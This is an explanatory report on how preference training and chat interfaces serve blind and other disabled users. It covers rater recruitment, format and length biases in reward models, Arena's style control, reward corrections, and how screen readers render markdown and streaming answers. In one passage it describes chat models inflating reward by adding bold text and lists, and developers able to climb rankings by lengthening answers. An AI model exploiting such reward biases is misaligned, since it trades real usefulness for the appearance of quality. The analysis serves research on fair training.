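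Raters who can use the page may still run out of time. Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk*, surveyed 1,000 workers and found that time limits and the way tasks were presented often failed to allow for disabled people's needs. Rechkemmer and Yin surveyed 1,200 workers in the United States and kept 1,097 responses after removing unreliable ones, including 181 from workers who reported a disability. Of these disabled workers, 40% had difficulty finishing tasks in time more often than "sometimes", and 38% needed another person's help that often. Both problems were less common among the other workers. In the previous two weeks, disabled workers were also somewhat less likely to have done voting tasks, which are probably the tasks in the survey most similar to choosing between two answers.

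When workers are paid by the item, slower workers earn less per hour. Ganguli and colleagues paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five red teaming conversations and found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, earning at least California's minimum wage of $15. In a follow-up survey by Rechkemmer and Yin, a man with neuromuscular disease said he usually took twice as long as other workers because he couldn't click fast enough. At half the pace, he would earn $7.50 to $9.50 an hour for the red teaming work. He might reasonably look for other work, and the dataset would lose his preferences even though nobody had excluded him.

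Quality checks may also filter out disabled workers. Nine of the 31 people in the follow-up survey had lost tasks or pay because a task didn't suit their condition. One, who has depression, PTSD and an anxiety disorder, believed some clients had rejected answers for not being "mainstream". On MTurk, a rejection lowers a worker's approval rating, and a low rating blocks access to well-paid tasks. Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues had already raised this problem in *Accessible Crowdwork?* (2015). They interviewed 17 disabled workers and job coaches, surveyed 631 disabled adults, and reported that the design of crowdwork could exclude disabled people and damage their reputations as workers.

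Zhang and colleagues used attention tests and checked raters' written explanations by hand. Such checks are sensible because careless labels do real damage, but they can change a dataset's results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from safety data, which reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many inconsistent answers don't express a real preference. Their study isn't about disability, but a rater who can't tell which button belongs to which answer would also look inconsistent. A developer who removed that rater would be right that the labels were unreliable, but might never learn that the page was the cause.

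Small losses at each stage add up. If 5% of potential raters were blind, and a blind person were 80% as likely as anyone else to continue at each of four stages, blind people would make up about 2% of the final pool. These numbers are invented, and no study cited here follows the same people from recruitment to the finished dataset. The MTurk surveys also reached only people who had joined the site, so their results leave out those who gave up earlier.

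Researchers who try to recruit disabled judges can find them. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) had disabled people compare human-written annotations with AI-written ones. The participants included 31 with a vision impairment and 20 with an intellectual or learning disability. *DisaBench* (2026), a test for disability-related harms in language models, employed four annotators whose experience covered low vision, limited mobility, neurodiversity and mental health. It capped their sessions at 60 to 90 minutes and let them hand distressing material to someone else. However, four people can't speak for every disability, and they labeled harm rather than choosing the more usable answer.

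### Sighted and blind judges of the same text

A shortage of disabled raters would matter less if other people made the same choices as disabled raters. The most direct tests of this come from research on chart and image descriptions, which sighted people have long written and checked for blind readers.

Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, divided the content of chart descriptions into four levels: how the chart is built (such as its axes), statistics (such as the highest value), overall trends, and context from outside the chart (such as the political events behind a sudden drop). Thirty blind and 90 sighted readers ranked the levels by usefulness. Both groups valued trends, but sighted readers also ranked context highly, while blind readers preferred statistics to context. A model trained only on the sighted readers' rankings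 would probably have learned to add context where many blind readers wanted statistics.

Whether raters see an image description in context also matters. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022), blind and low-vision people rated image descriptions and placed a high value on details that connected an image to the article around it. The researchers also tested automatic scoring methods that used only the image and its description, and these predicted the ratings poorly. A sighted rater who isn't shown the article lacks the same information.

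*Sightation Counts* (2025) offers the best evidence that sighted raters can stand in for blind ones. The researchers considered descriptions written by sighted people expensive and often inadequate for blind readers, so they had AI models describe diagrams and asked sighted people only to assess the descriptions. They used these assessments to build a training dataset covering about 5,000 diagrams. Teachers of visually impaired students, who were themselves blind or had low vision, found the results useful. This suggests that sighted people may be better at judging descriptions for blind readers than at writing them, but it doesn't show that blind people would have chosen the same description from each pair.

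A defender of current practice could argue that most comparisons depend on whether an answer is correct and relevant, and that sighted raters can judge both perfectly well. This is convincing for correctness, since factual errors hurt all users alike and a sighted person can check a diagram's description against the original. It is less certain for relevance, because the two groups of readers in the chart study disagreed about what was relevant. Their disagreement may be partly specific to charts, since sighted readers could already see much of what they would have learned from the statistics. With a written answer about sleep, both groups start from the same text, so their views of what is relevant could well be closer.

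None of the three studies tests whether sighted raters can judge how easily a blind person could move through a long answer. A chart description is usually short enough to hear in full, so its readers have little use for headings. Sighted raters could learn to check whether a heading has the right hidden tag, but they would find it harder to judge how much the heading helps someone who would otherwise have to listen to the whole answer.

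Studies with disabled participants also tend to be small. In *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?*, Mack, McDonnell and colleagues (2021) reviewed papers from 1994 to 2019 and found a median of 13 participants in groups of disabled people and older adults. If 13 blind people each choose between two answers and split about evenly, the margin of error is roughly 27 percentage points. A study of that size could easily miss a moderate difference between blind and sighted raters, so a finding of no difference would be weak grounds for leaving blind raters out.

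## Why preference training favours long, heavily formatted answers

Sighted raters tend to choose answers with visible structure, even though they can usually follow an answer without headings. When they compare two long answers on a screen, they see the title, bold phrases and list before reading a sentence, and may take them as signs of a careful answer. Training can amplify a mild preference for structure until the model formats nearly every answer this way, even when the user will hear it.

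### The preference in the labels

The preference for longer answers is barely visible in one older dataset, released by Anthropic, but larger on Arena. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) measured about 160,000 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset and found that chosen answers were on average 16 characters, or about three words, longer than rejected ones. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 Arena votes, in which winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Winning answers also contained bold text and lists more often.

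*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked at 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. Answers with list-style formatting beat answers without it 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a chat application whose users occasionally compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also favored answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they associated the wait with deeper thinking. Since 88.6% of these users had a college degree, their preference for long answers is a poor guide to what Sophie can read.

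These figures don't separate appearance from substance, because longer answers often contain more useful information. To separate them, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that two versions differed mainly in one feature. In one pair, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of the same benefits. Reward models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

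That result counts against the view that reward models are wrong to favour structure. It may be somewhat inflated, since the instructions told participants to pay close attention to formatting. The study also admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 99%, which could have excluded disabled workers who had lost tasks because of poor design. On jargon, however, the reward models disagreed with most people on more than half of the pairs, usually because the models scored needless technical vocabulary too highly. Jargon is probably a bigger problem for Sophie than lists are.

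### From preference to habit

If answers differed only in formatting, a 65.5% preference for formatted answers would move a model from formatting half its answers to formatting more than 99% of them. This uses the same calculation as the hypothetical vote above, again with β = 0.1.

Formatting is also an easy way for a model to increase its reward. It can add bold text to its answer to almost any prompt, whereas improving the content means finding a better tip or avoiding a mistake, which it may not be able to do. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues give this as the reason that training amplifies format biases so readily, and their paper was an early demonstration of how these biases carry through every stage from preference labels to the trained model.

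In a study of seven patterns, both people and GPT-4 favored five: long answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure". GPT-4 usually favored them more strongly, and it also favored links and emojis, which people did not. GPT-4's preferences matter because AI models now supply many preference labels. The biases were weaker in a dataset for which GPT-4 had first scored each answer on specific qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

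Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then removed each pattern from answers that contained it, creating 200 pairs per pattern that were otherwise identical. The table shows how often each automatic judge favoured the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. A neutral judge would score 50%.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
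| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

These rates measure how consistently a judge favors a pattern, but not how much weight it gives the pattern. Even a tiny bonus for bold text decides every comparison between otherwise identical answers. But the bonus can also outweigh content. For example, two models gave the same correct length for the shadow of a 60-meter building, and GPT-4 favored the more rigorous answer. When the researchers bolded parts of the other answer, GPT-4 favored that one instead.

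OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, but not those towards bold text or lists. It favoured bold text less than FsfairX did, and lists more.

Next, the team tested how little data it takes to create a bias. They trained a reward model on comparisons with no answers containing the patterns, and it was almost neutral about lists, preferring the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list won. The rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about one pair in 700, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. In a parallel test with bold text, the rate reached 88% at 0.7%. The added pairs differed only in the pattern, so they taught the model to prefer it far more efficiently than ordinary comparisons would. This sensitivity could also help disabled users, since a developer might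 need only a few hundred well-designed pairs to teach a reward model that some feature matters.

Finally, the researchers used these reward models to train chat models. For ordinary DPO, the chat model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst as the chosen and rejected answers. The starting model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training increased both, even with the reward model whose data contained neither. A second experiment repeated the cycle for three rounds, with the updated model writing new answers each time. One round on 20,000 prompts made the chat model about as biased as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and further rounds increased the bias. Reinforcement learning also produced a stronger bias than ordinary DPO. The experiments used small models with 8 billion parameters, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists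 than of how large its effect is in today's leading models.

### Style control in public rankings

Arena ranks models by their votes, so a developer could climb its leaderboard by making answers longer. In August 2024 the site, then called Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. They add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

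P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ·z)

Here s is the strength of each model, z measures how much the two answers differ in style, and γ is the weight voters give to that difference. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (z = 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (z = 0.33). Further terms cover headings, bold text and lists. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates s and γ together, but the ranking uses only s.

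The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) lists the style weights as 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Length therefore mattered about eight times as much as headings to Arena's voters. This supports the view that people have a mild taste for formatting and that some automatic judges exaggerate it, although longer answers also tend to contain more formatting, so the two effects are hard to separate. Li and colleagues add that length may reflect real quality, for instance when an answer explains its reasoning, in which case the correction also removes credit for good explanations.

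Arena is still changing its style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it switched its ranking for search models back to the uncorrected formula in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added terms for two new biases, including one towards the answer on the left.

### Corrections to the reward model

A corrected ranking doesn't change how any model writes. For that, developers have to correct the reward used in training, and the usual method is again to estimate the effect of a feature and subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard form:

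r′(answer) = r(answer) − g·φ(answer)

As before, φ is the amount of the feature, such as the number of list items, and g is the average rise in reward per unit of that feature, with other measured features held fixed. Suppose a reward model scores the formatted sleep answer, B, at 2.0 and the short answer, A, at 1.1. If φ is 10 formatting marks for B and 0 for A, and g is 0.08, the correction lowers B's score to 1.2. The remaining lead of 0.1 would reflect B's extra tips.

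Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for the effect of formatting, and discarded the second. This reduced the model's preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. Deleting every comparison that contained these formatting patterns removed 57% of the data and produced a clearly worse reward model.

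Some attempts to correct reward models' bias towards long answers overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer. An older model gave wordy answers extra credit. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated their training data to avoid this, penalized wordiness so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

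*Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows the same trade-off on RM-Bench, a test whose hard pairs set a plain correct answer against an elaborate wrong one, while its easy pairs set an elaborate correct answer against a plain wrong one. Correcting for length alone raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 42% to 72%, but lowered it on the easy pairs from 87.6% to 46.3%, which is worse than guessing. Bharadwaj and colleagues also overcorrected when they retrained reward models against structure. The models had already favoured structure about as much as people did, so retraining increased their disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%, though it helped with jargon.

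Test design can hide such errors. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in one part of RewardBench 2, a widely used test, the longer and more heavily formatted answers are mostly the rejected ones. A reward model could do well there just by giving lower scores to long, formatted answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a more natural test built from Arena votes. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter answer, and the rejected answer is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. To pass, a reward model has to predict when people prefer a shorter answer.

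A correction that reduces the bias it targets may still cause other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, a small chat model wrote shorter answers but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias to another feature, so developers have to examine what the model writes after training. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had succeeded.

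It is unclear whether chat models now format less by default, though answer B, Lambert's example of current writing, is heavily formatted. In September 2025, Scale AI found that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, didn't consistently use markdown when developers accessed them directly instead of through ChatGPT, and both ranked low. Correcting for markdown moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, so a developer whose model formats less can still lose votes on any ranking without that correction.

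### Opposite needs and a neutral score

Even a perfect correction has a serious limit for disabled users, because it sets the value of formatting to zero for everyone. Lakshmi navigates by headings and would benefit from more of them, while Ade would benefit from fewer when he listens. The corrected reward model does not reward the formatting that suits either of them.

If formatted and plain answers earn the same reward, preference training won't make answers plainer. A model that formatted 80% of its answers before preference training would still format 80% afterwards. An earlier stage of training would have set that rate, regardless of who is asking or how they will receive the answer.

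A length penalty also penalizes the extra words needed to explain a hard word to Sophie, as if they were padding. People who hear answers seem to favor length less than readers do, so a correction estimated from readers' votes would be the wrong size for them. Some corrections are also too coarse to distinguish useful formatting from decoration. Scale AI's, for example, counts all markdown elements together, so a heading counts the same as a bold word.

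A defender of current training could reasonably argue that developers should leave this preference alone because structure helps many readers. People chose structured versions even when the content was the same, and headings help many screen reader users as well as Sophie. Removing structure from every answer to suit listeners would make many answers worse for Lakshmi and Sophie.

But the reply works better for headings than for formatting in general. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test headings. Most of the judges favored bold text most strongly of the three patterns in the table above, and bold text doesn't help Lakshmi navigate.

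## How markdown reaches a screen reader user

Whether the model's headings and lists help Lakshmi depends on how the chat application, and then her screen reader, handles them.

### One answer in three renderings

Suppose Lakshmi asks about caffeine and the model writes this short answer, which has a heading with an emoji, a nested list, a phrase in bold and a table:

```
  ## Caffeine and sleep 🌙

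  - **Stop early**
    - No coffee after noon
    - No cola after dinner
  - Try herbal tea

  | Drink | Last cup |
  |---|---|
  | Coffee | Noon |
  | Black tea | 4 pm |
```

A sighted reader sees a large heading with a moon beside it, a list with two indented points under a bold "Stop early", and a small table. To find out about tea, the reader glances at the table's bottom row.

If the application has also produced correct HTML, the code behind a web page, a screen reader going from top to bottom says roughly this:

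> Heading level 2, Caffeine and sleep, crescent moon. List with 2 items. Bullet, Stop early. List with 2 items. Bullet, No coffee after noon. Bullet, No cola after dinner. Out of list. Bullet, Try herbal tea. Out of list. Table with 3 rows and 2 columns. Row 1, column 1, Drink. Column 2, Last cup. Row 2, Drink, column 1, Coffee. Last cup, column 2, Noon. Row 3, Drink, column 1, Black tea. Last cup, column 2, 4 pm. Out of table.

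The exact words vary between screen readers. Most don't announce bold type unless the user has asked for it, so "Stop early" loses its emphasis. They read the emoji aloud by name, sometimes awkwardly. NVDA's *Add tests for symbol levels (PR #13305)*, a developers' note, records that the screen reader could read the T-shirt emoji as "t dash shirt" when the user had turned on all symbols.

In the third rendering, the application skips the conversion and passes on the raw markdown. With all punctuation turned on, Lakshmi hears something like this:

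> Number number Caffeine and sleep crescent moon. Dash star star Stop early star star. Dash No coffee after noon. Dash No cola after dinner. Dash Try herbal tea. Bar Drink bar Last cup bar. Bar dash dash dash bar dash dash dash bar. Bar Coffee bar Noon bar. Bar Black tea bar 4 pm bar.

The answer has 25 words. The raw version takes 55 words to speak and the correctly rendered version takes 82, but the rendered version's structure lets Lakshmi skip to the part she needs. In NVDA she can press T to jump to the table, then go down two rows and move one column to the right. After those four keystrokes she hears "Last cup, column 2, 4 pm", which tells her what the time refers to. In the raw version, T finds no table and H finds no heading, and she can't tell from "bar Black tea bar 4 pm bar" what happens at 4 pm.

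How many of the symbols Lakshmi hears depends on her settings. In *too silent*, a discussion among NVDA users, one user explains that the punctuation setting runs from none to all and that each symbol has its own level within that range. Eleven Ways' *How screen readers read special characters* reports tests of NVDA and VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, at their default setting, which was "some" in both. VoiceOver users can also have the program say "star" instead of "asterisk" or ignore the symbol. In an older test by Deque, an accessibility company, NVDA skipped plus and equals signs and read a simple sum as "five two seven". If Lakshmi's screen reader skips every symbol, she hears the end of the raw answer as "Drink Last cup Coffee Noon Black tea 4 pm", which still has no table structure.

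Users have run into several versions of this fault. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed blind people who complained that screen readers spoke the code in forum posts symbol by symbol, as in "space, space, slash, slash, asterisk". A user called garagewizard, in *ChatGPT Read Aloud accessibility bug*, reports that ChatGPT's own text-to-speech feature spoke the borders of quotations as extra words. A developer called wiscer (2026), in *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on Gemini*, found the opposite fault, with NVDA saying nothing for a formula shown on screen in one of Gemini's answers. These individual reports establish that such faults occur, but not how often.

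### Lists, headings and reading in order

Ten of the 14 blind users whom Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed wanted AI tools to give structured, step-by-step answers rather than long conversational paragraphs. The participants, aged 33 to 73, all used screen readers and sought help with computer problems from both accessibility forums and tools such as ChatGPT. Five had asked for steps and received paragraphs anyway. One woman, who has been blind from birth and uses JAWS, described an answer that put three actions into a single sentence. By the time she had finished the first, she had forgotten the others and had to go back. She valued lists because she could jump between them, and found a giant block of text "almost impossible to skim". All 14 participants stressed the importance of headings on forums, and they liked sites that give every post its own heading.

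Here the models had formatted too little, which counts against the assumption that heavy formatting is the main problem. However, the participants were recalling past frustrations, and the researchers didn't count how often a model ignored a request for steps. The topic also suits lists, because someone fixing a screen reader setting has to carry out one action, check the result and come back for the next. People don't use an answer about whether to trust a news story in this way.

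In the same interviews, participants said that announcements of structure, such as "heading level 2" and "link", added to the clutter of forum threads and made it easier to lose track of the conversation. Listening to a thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes. Forum pages also carry usernames, dates and advertisements, so a chat answer should be less tiring, but the announcements work the same way in both. In the caffeine example, they account for most of the 57 extra words. A heading over a section of ten sentences adds little listening time and may save a lot, but putting one over every sentence would add far more time than it saved.

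The use of headings also varies with skill. In WebAIM's survey, about two thirds of respondents would first try the headings on a long page. The share was 72.1% among people who called their screen reader skills advanced and 41.4% among beginners, though the beginner figure is rough because only 60 answered. Across all skill levels, 12.5% would use the browser's search function first and 9.7% would read through the page. Someone who reads straight through hears every structural announcement and gets little benefit from them. Heading levels were very or somewhat useful to 88.3% of respondents. A model that chooses a heading level for its type size, and puts a subsection on the same level as the section above it, removes information that most of these users want.

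*Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing structured and plain answers. The researchers studied 16 programmers who use screen readers, 13 blind and three with low vision, as they worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Each participant took a tutorial, attempted a programming task and then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks. All but one returned for a second interview. Reviewing Copilot's output took longer than any other activity in the task, at nearly 12 minutes out of an average of 61.

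Copilot presents its answers in a message list, which keeps headings, buttons and code blocks, and in an "accessible view", a single window of plain text that users read with the arrow keys. During the task, participants opened the accessible view 3.4 times on average and the message list 2.5 times. Many liked the plain text because it was easy to learn and took few keystrokes. One said he could be sure it would open at the top. But removing the structure also removed information. One participant reported that the view sometimes contained markup or showed tables in a form that was hard to interpret. Another found changed code there without its file name.

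The man who had liked where the view opened came to prefer the message list, where he could press H for the next heading and E for the next code block. Another participant still preferred the plain view at the second interview because the message list needed too many keystrokes. Others found the message list hard to use when a reply was long. One asked for a table of contents, and one wanted headings between the successive fixes that Copilot had put into a single block. All of them were reading long answers full of code, so they may have found structure more useful than someone asking an everyday question, such as one about tea, would.

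Raw markdown symbols harm blind users, but so do long paragraphs without a landmark. The evidence therefore doesn't support a blanket claim that markdown harms them. Whether a given heading or table helps depends on whether the application renders it, how much other structure surrounds it, and whether the user knows the commands for jumping to it and wants to use them.

The same text can work well for a person in one setting and badly in another. At her desk, Lakshmi can move around the caffeine table cell by cell, but if she copies the markdown into Notepad to keep it, she hears the bars and dashes. Eight participants in the interview study kept notes of instructions they had found, some in Notepad. People also switch between devices and screen readers. In WebAIM's survey, 49% used a screen reader about equally on a computer and on a phone or tablet, and 70.3% used more than one screen reader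 on a computer.

Recruiting blind raters for preference data could backfire if the rating page leaves markdown unconverted. A blind rater would then reasonably vote against an answer with a table. The reward model receives only the text, so it would learn to score tables lower, including for blind users whose applications render them properly.

### Answers that arrive while the user is listening

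Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A sighted user can watch the words appear, but a screen reader generally doesn't announce a change elsewhere on the page unless the developer has marked that part as a live region. Soueidan's *Accessible notifications with ARIA Live Regions (Part 1)* describes live regions as a notification system mainly for screen reader users. If the developer makes a region "polite", the screen reader waits for the user to pause before announcing a change, according to MDN's *ARIA live regions*. An "assertive" region is supposed to interrupt.

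Screen readers don't follow the polite and assertive settings consistently. In *Live Region Support*, Roselli (2026) tested seven combinations of screen reader and browser. NVDA and JAWS treated both settings as polite and announced updates at the first break in their reading, which could be mid-sentence. On a Mac, VoiceOver never announced polite updates while it was reading a page continuously, and an assertive update made it stop reading. In the braille viewers of several screen readers, even polite updates appeared immediately, so a braille reader could lose the line they were reading. Roselli isn't a daily screen reader user and tested braille with on-screen viewers instead of real displays. The VoiceOver problems also affect fairly few people who use a screen reader on a computer, since only 6.5% of WebAIM's respondents named VoiceOver as their main one.

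Streaming makes it harder for developers to decide whether to put an answer in a live region. If they do, the screen reader may make a new announcement each time text is added. If they don't, the user may get no sign that the answer has arrived. People have reported both problems on claude.ai. In *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai*, wiscer (2026) tested the site with NVDA and heard no announcement when an answer was complete, so the user had to keep going back to check. In a comment below that report, a blind NVDA user describes the screen reader repeatedly reading partial text as it arrived, and shares having written a script that blocks those announcements and announces the completed answer once. The two accounts may reflect different versions of the site. The tester also develops a browser extension that addresses such problems, and so has a reason to look for them.

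Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025) compared four chat tools more systematically in *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*. Three blind experts, each with more than 20 years of screen reader experience, used the tools with JAWS, while two sighted experts inspected the pages and their code. The experts found large differences in what a user hears, although an automatic checker had scored all four pages above 90% for accessibility.

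| Tool | While writing | When finished | Moving between turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Announces that it is generating a response | Screen reader reads the answer automatically | Headings such as "You said" and "ChatGPT said" |
| Microsoft Copilot | Nothing | Screen reader reads the answer automatically | Similar headings |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded", without the answer | Headings that contain the user's question |
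| Perplexity | "Pending", but not reliably | Nothing automatic | No headings |

Automatic reading didn't solve everything. Users of all four tools needed many commands to get back to an answer and hear it again or go through it line by line, and in ChatGPT they had to pass several links and buttons on the way. The application also adds the headings in the last column around each message. Even if a model wrote perfectly structured answers for Perplexity, no heading would mark where each answer begins. Leporini and colleagues call their findings exploratory, because five experts can't represent blind users in general.

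Such findings also go out of date quickly or apply only to one combination of software. In wiscer's test of Gemini in March 2026, NVDA did not announce the end of an answer or any way to jump to an earlier exchange. On the podcast That Real Blind Tech Show, a host tried Gemini's website with Safari on a Mac and gave it an A for its headings and ease of navigation.

Users also disagree about how much they want to hear. In Chen and colleagues' study, one programmer liked automatic reading because it took no effort, while another wanted only a sound because a long answer read straight through was hard to follow. Copilot also repeated the word "progress" while it worked. One participant said this kept interrupting him as he tried to read the part that had already arrived, so he had to replay the same sentence. Another was happy with a continuous sound during generation because he could do something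 else until it stopped.

Developers who have considered this problem tend to announce when a response starts and finishes, rather than each piece of text as it streams in. In *Ask Rovo*, a bug report about its own AI assistant, Atlassian recommends a message when the assistant starts and another when the response is ready, and advises against frequent updates in between. For *Touching or Chatting* (2026), He, McCracken and colleagues built a chatbot for a study with 12 blind or low-vision participants and refined it with a blind co-author. It announces "AI is thinking", reads out new answers, and marks the user's messages and the chatbot's replies with different heading levels. The researchers didn't test this design against another, so its benefit hasn't been measured.

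### Visual wording and missing shortcuts

Even if the application converts every symbol correctly and the screen reader speaks every word, Lakshmi won't know which button to press from an instruction such as "click the button on the left". She needs something like "press Tab until you hear 'Share, button', then press Enter".

Participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' interviews said that ChatGPT and Gemini told them to click the green button or look at a screenshot, even after they had mentioned being blind. Other answers used phrases like "click here" or "navigate to that" without naming anything. One man said he was stuck without the exact name of the button or the keyboard shortcut. The need is common, since 40.6% of WebAIM's respondents said they use AI for guidance with online tasks.

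Wrong shortcuts can be hard for a blind user to detect. One participant received shortcuts that didn't exist in JAWS, and another, who had asked about JAWS, got steps for VoiceOver mixed in. He went through the menus repeatedly before he realized that the model had probably drawn on an earlier conversation about his iPhone. A sighted person can often see at once that a menu lacks an item, but a blind person may have to go through the whole menu and then still wonder whether they missed it. Some advice is also risky. One participant refused to follow advice to "just reset it" because a reset could erase the settings he relied on to use the computer at all.

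Unlike failed rendering, these faults are in the text, so a reward model could learn to penalize them. It is hard to get the labels needed to train it to do so. A sighted rater has no reason to vote against "click the green button" and may well find it clearer than the button's name alone. The rater also can't easily check a shortcut for a screen reader they have never used. A VoiceOver command is wrong for someone using JAWS, and the prompt may not mention either.

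Code raises a subtler form of the same problem. In *LLM impact on BLV programming*, Chandrasekar, Couvillion and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five coding tools and found that some of their answers assumed the reader could see where things were on the screen. The tools also laid out their answers to the same prompt differently, so users couldn't learn a single way to skim them. The researchers then watched five blind or low-vision programmers look for errors in two short programs. ChatGPT and the programming console both correctly reported an error in a function call on line 19. That line contained two calls to the same function, so the line number was precise enough only for someone who could see the whole line at once. Two participants listened from left to right, stopped at the first call and couldn't understand what was wrong with it. One eventually found the second call.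 The other changed a similar call elsewhere in the program and never recovered from the mistake.

Removing every visual description would be a mistake, because a blind user may have some sight or may need to discuss a screen or a chart with a sighted colleague. "The green Share button" can therefore help more people than "the Share button", and the color does harm only when it replaces the name, as in "the green button".

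Some things are hard to convey in words. In their chart study, He and colleagues taught each participant two advanced types of chart. Both lessons included a written explanation and a chatbot, and one also included a 3D-printed chart to touch. A participant who has been blind from birth said people who have never seen struggle with ideas such as shading or a "densely populated" area of a chart. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the lesson with the printed chart, and several said it gave them a picture of the layout that helped them ask the chatbot better questions. But the researchers scored their understanding of the chart type no higher, with 30% of answers fully correct after that lesson and 32% after the other. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a real benefit, but the scores are a reason to measure understanding as well as preference.

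## How preferences change when answers are heard

At 150 words a minute, a normal speed for human speech, a 180-word answer takes 72 seconds to hear. Extra detail takes up every listener's time, while a reader can find the useful line in a few seconds and skip the rest.

Radio writers have long written for listeners, and Cho and colleagues collected rules from their handbooks, such as giving each idea its own sentence, putting the subject near the start, and avoiding hyphenated adjectives and long runs of names and numbers. But a radio audience can't ask a follow-up question, so the rules might not suit a chat model. The researchers therefore asked people to judge a model's answers both by reading them and by listening to them.

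### Ratings on the page and by ear

The study used 80 questions that someone might ask aloud, such as why camels can survive for so long without water. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and text-to-speech software read them out. Three people judged each spoken answer, for 240 judgments in total. Every rater did both a reading task and a listening task, in random order. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

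| Quality | Read | Heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness hardly changed, which fits the argument that ordinary raters can judge these qualities on everyone's behalf. However, these scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected a difference. Scores for amount of information, length and ease of understanding were all significantly lower when answers were heard. Length fell the most, and 90% of the lower marks for it went to answers that were too long rather than too short.

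### Training on choices made by ear

Cho and colleagues then built a preference dataset, SpeechPref, from about 20,000 pairs of spoken answers. To vary how well the answers suited listening, they used three models, four sets of instructions and three settings for randomness, and added the human-written answers from the original dataset. One set of instructions asked only for a helpful voice assistant, while another asked for language below a fifth-grade reading level. Raters heard the question and both answers without ever seeing the text, and couldn't vote until they had played everything to the end.

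The project's 71 raters came from English-speaking countries. Before joining, each labeled ten examples that the researchers had also labeled, and had to agree with them well beyond chance (above 0.6, where 1 is perfect). Those who fell short got feedback and tried again. The test guards against careless work but also favors people who listen as the researchers do. Someone used to very fast speech, and who therefore wanted fuller answers, might have failed it or learned to vote against their own preference.

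The researchers used the labels to train two small open models, OLMo and Falcon, each with 7 billion parameters. Training with DPO and training with reinforcement learning and a reward model worked about equally well. The researchers also gave the models written instructions for speech and a few sample answers, both with and without this training. The table shows the average number of words per answer, with DPO used for the trained versions.

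| Model | Original | Instructions and samples | Training only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo | 211 | 109 | 175 | 96 |
| Falcon | 45 | 48 | 41 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

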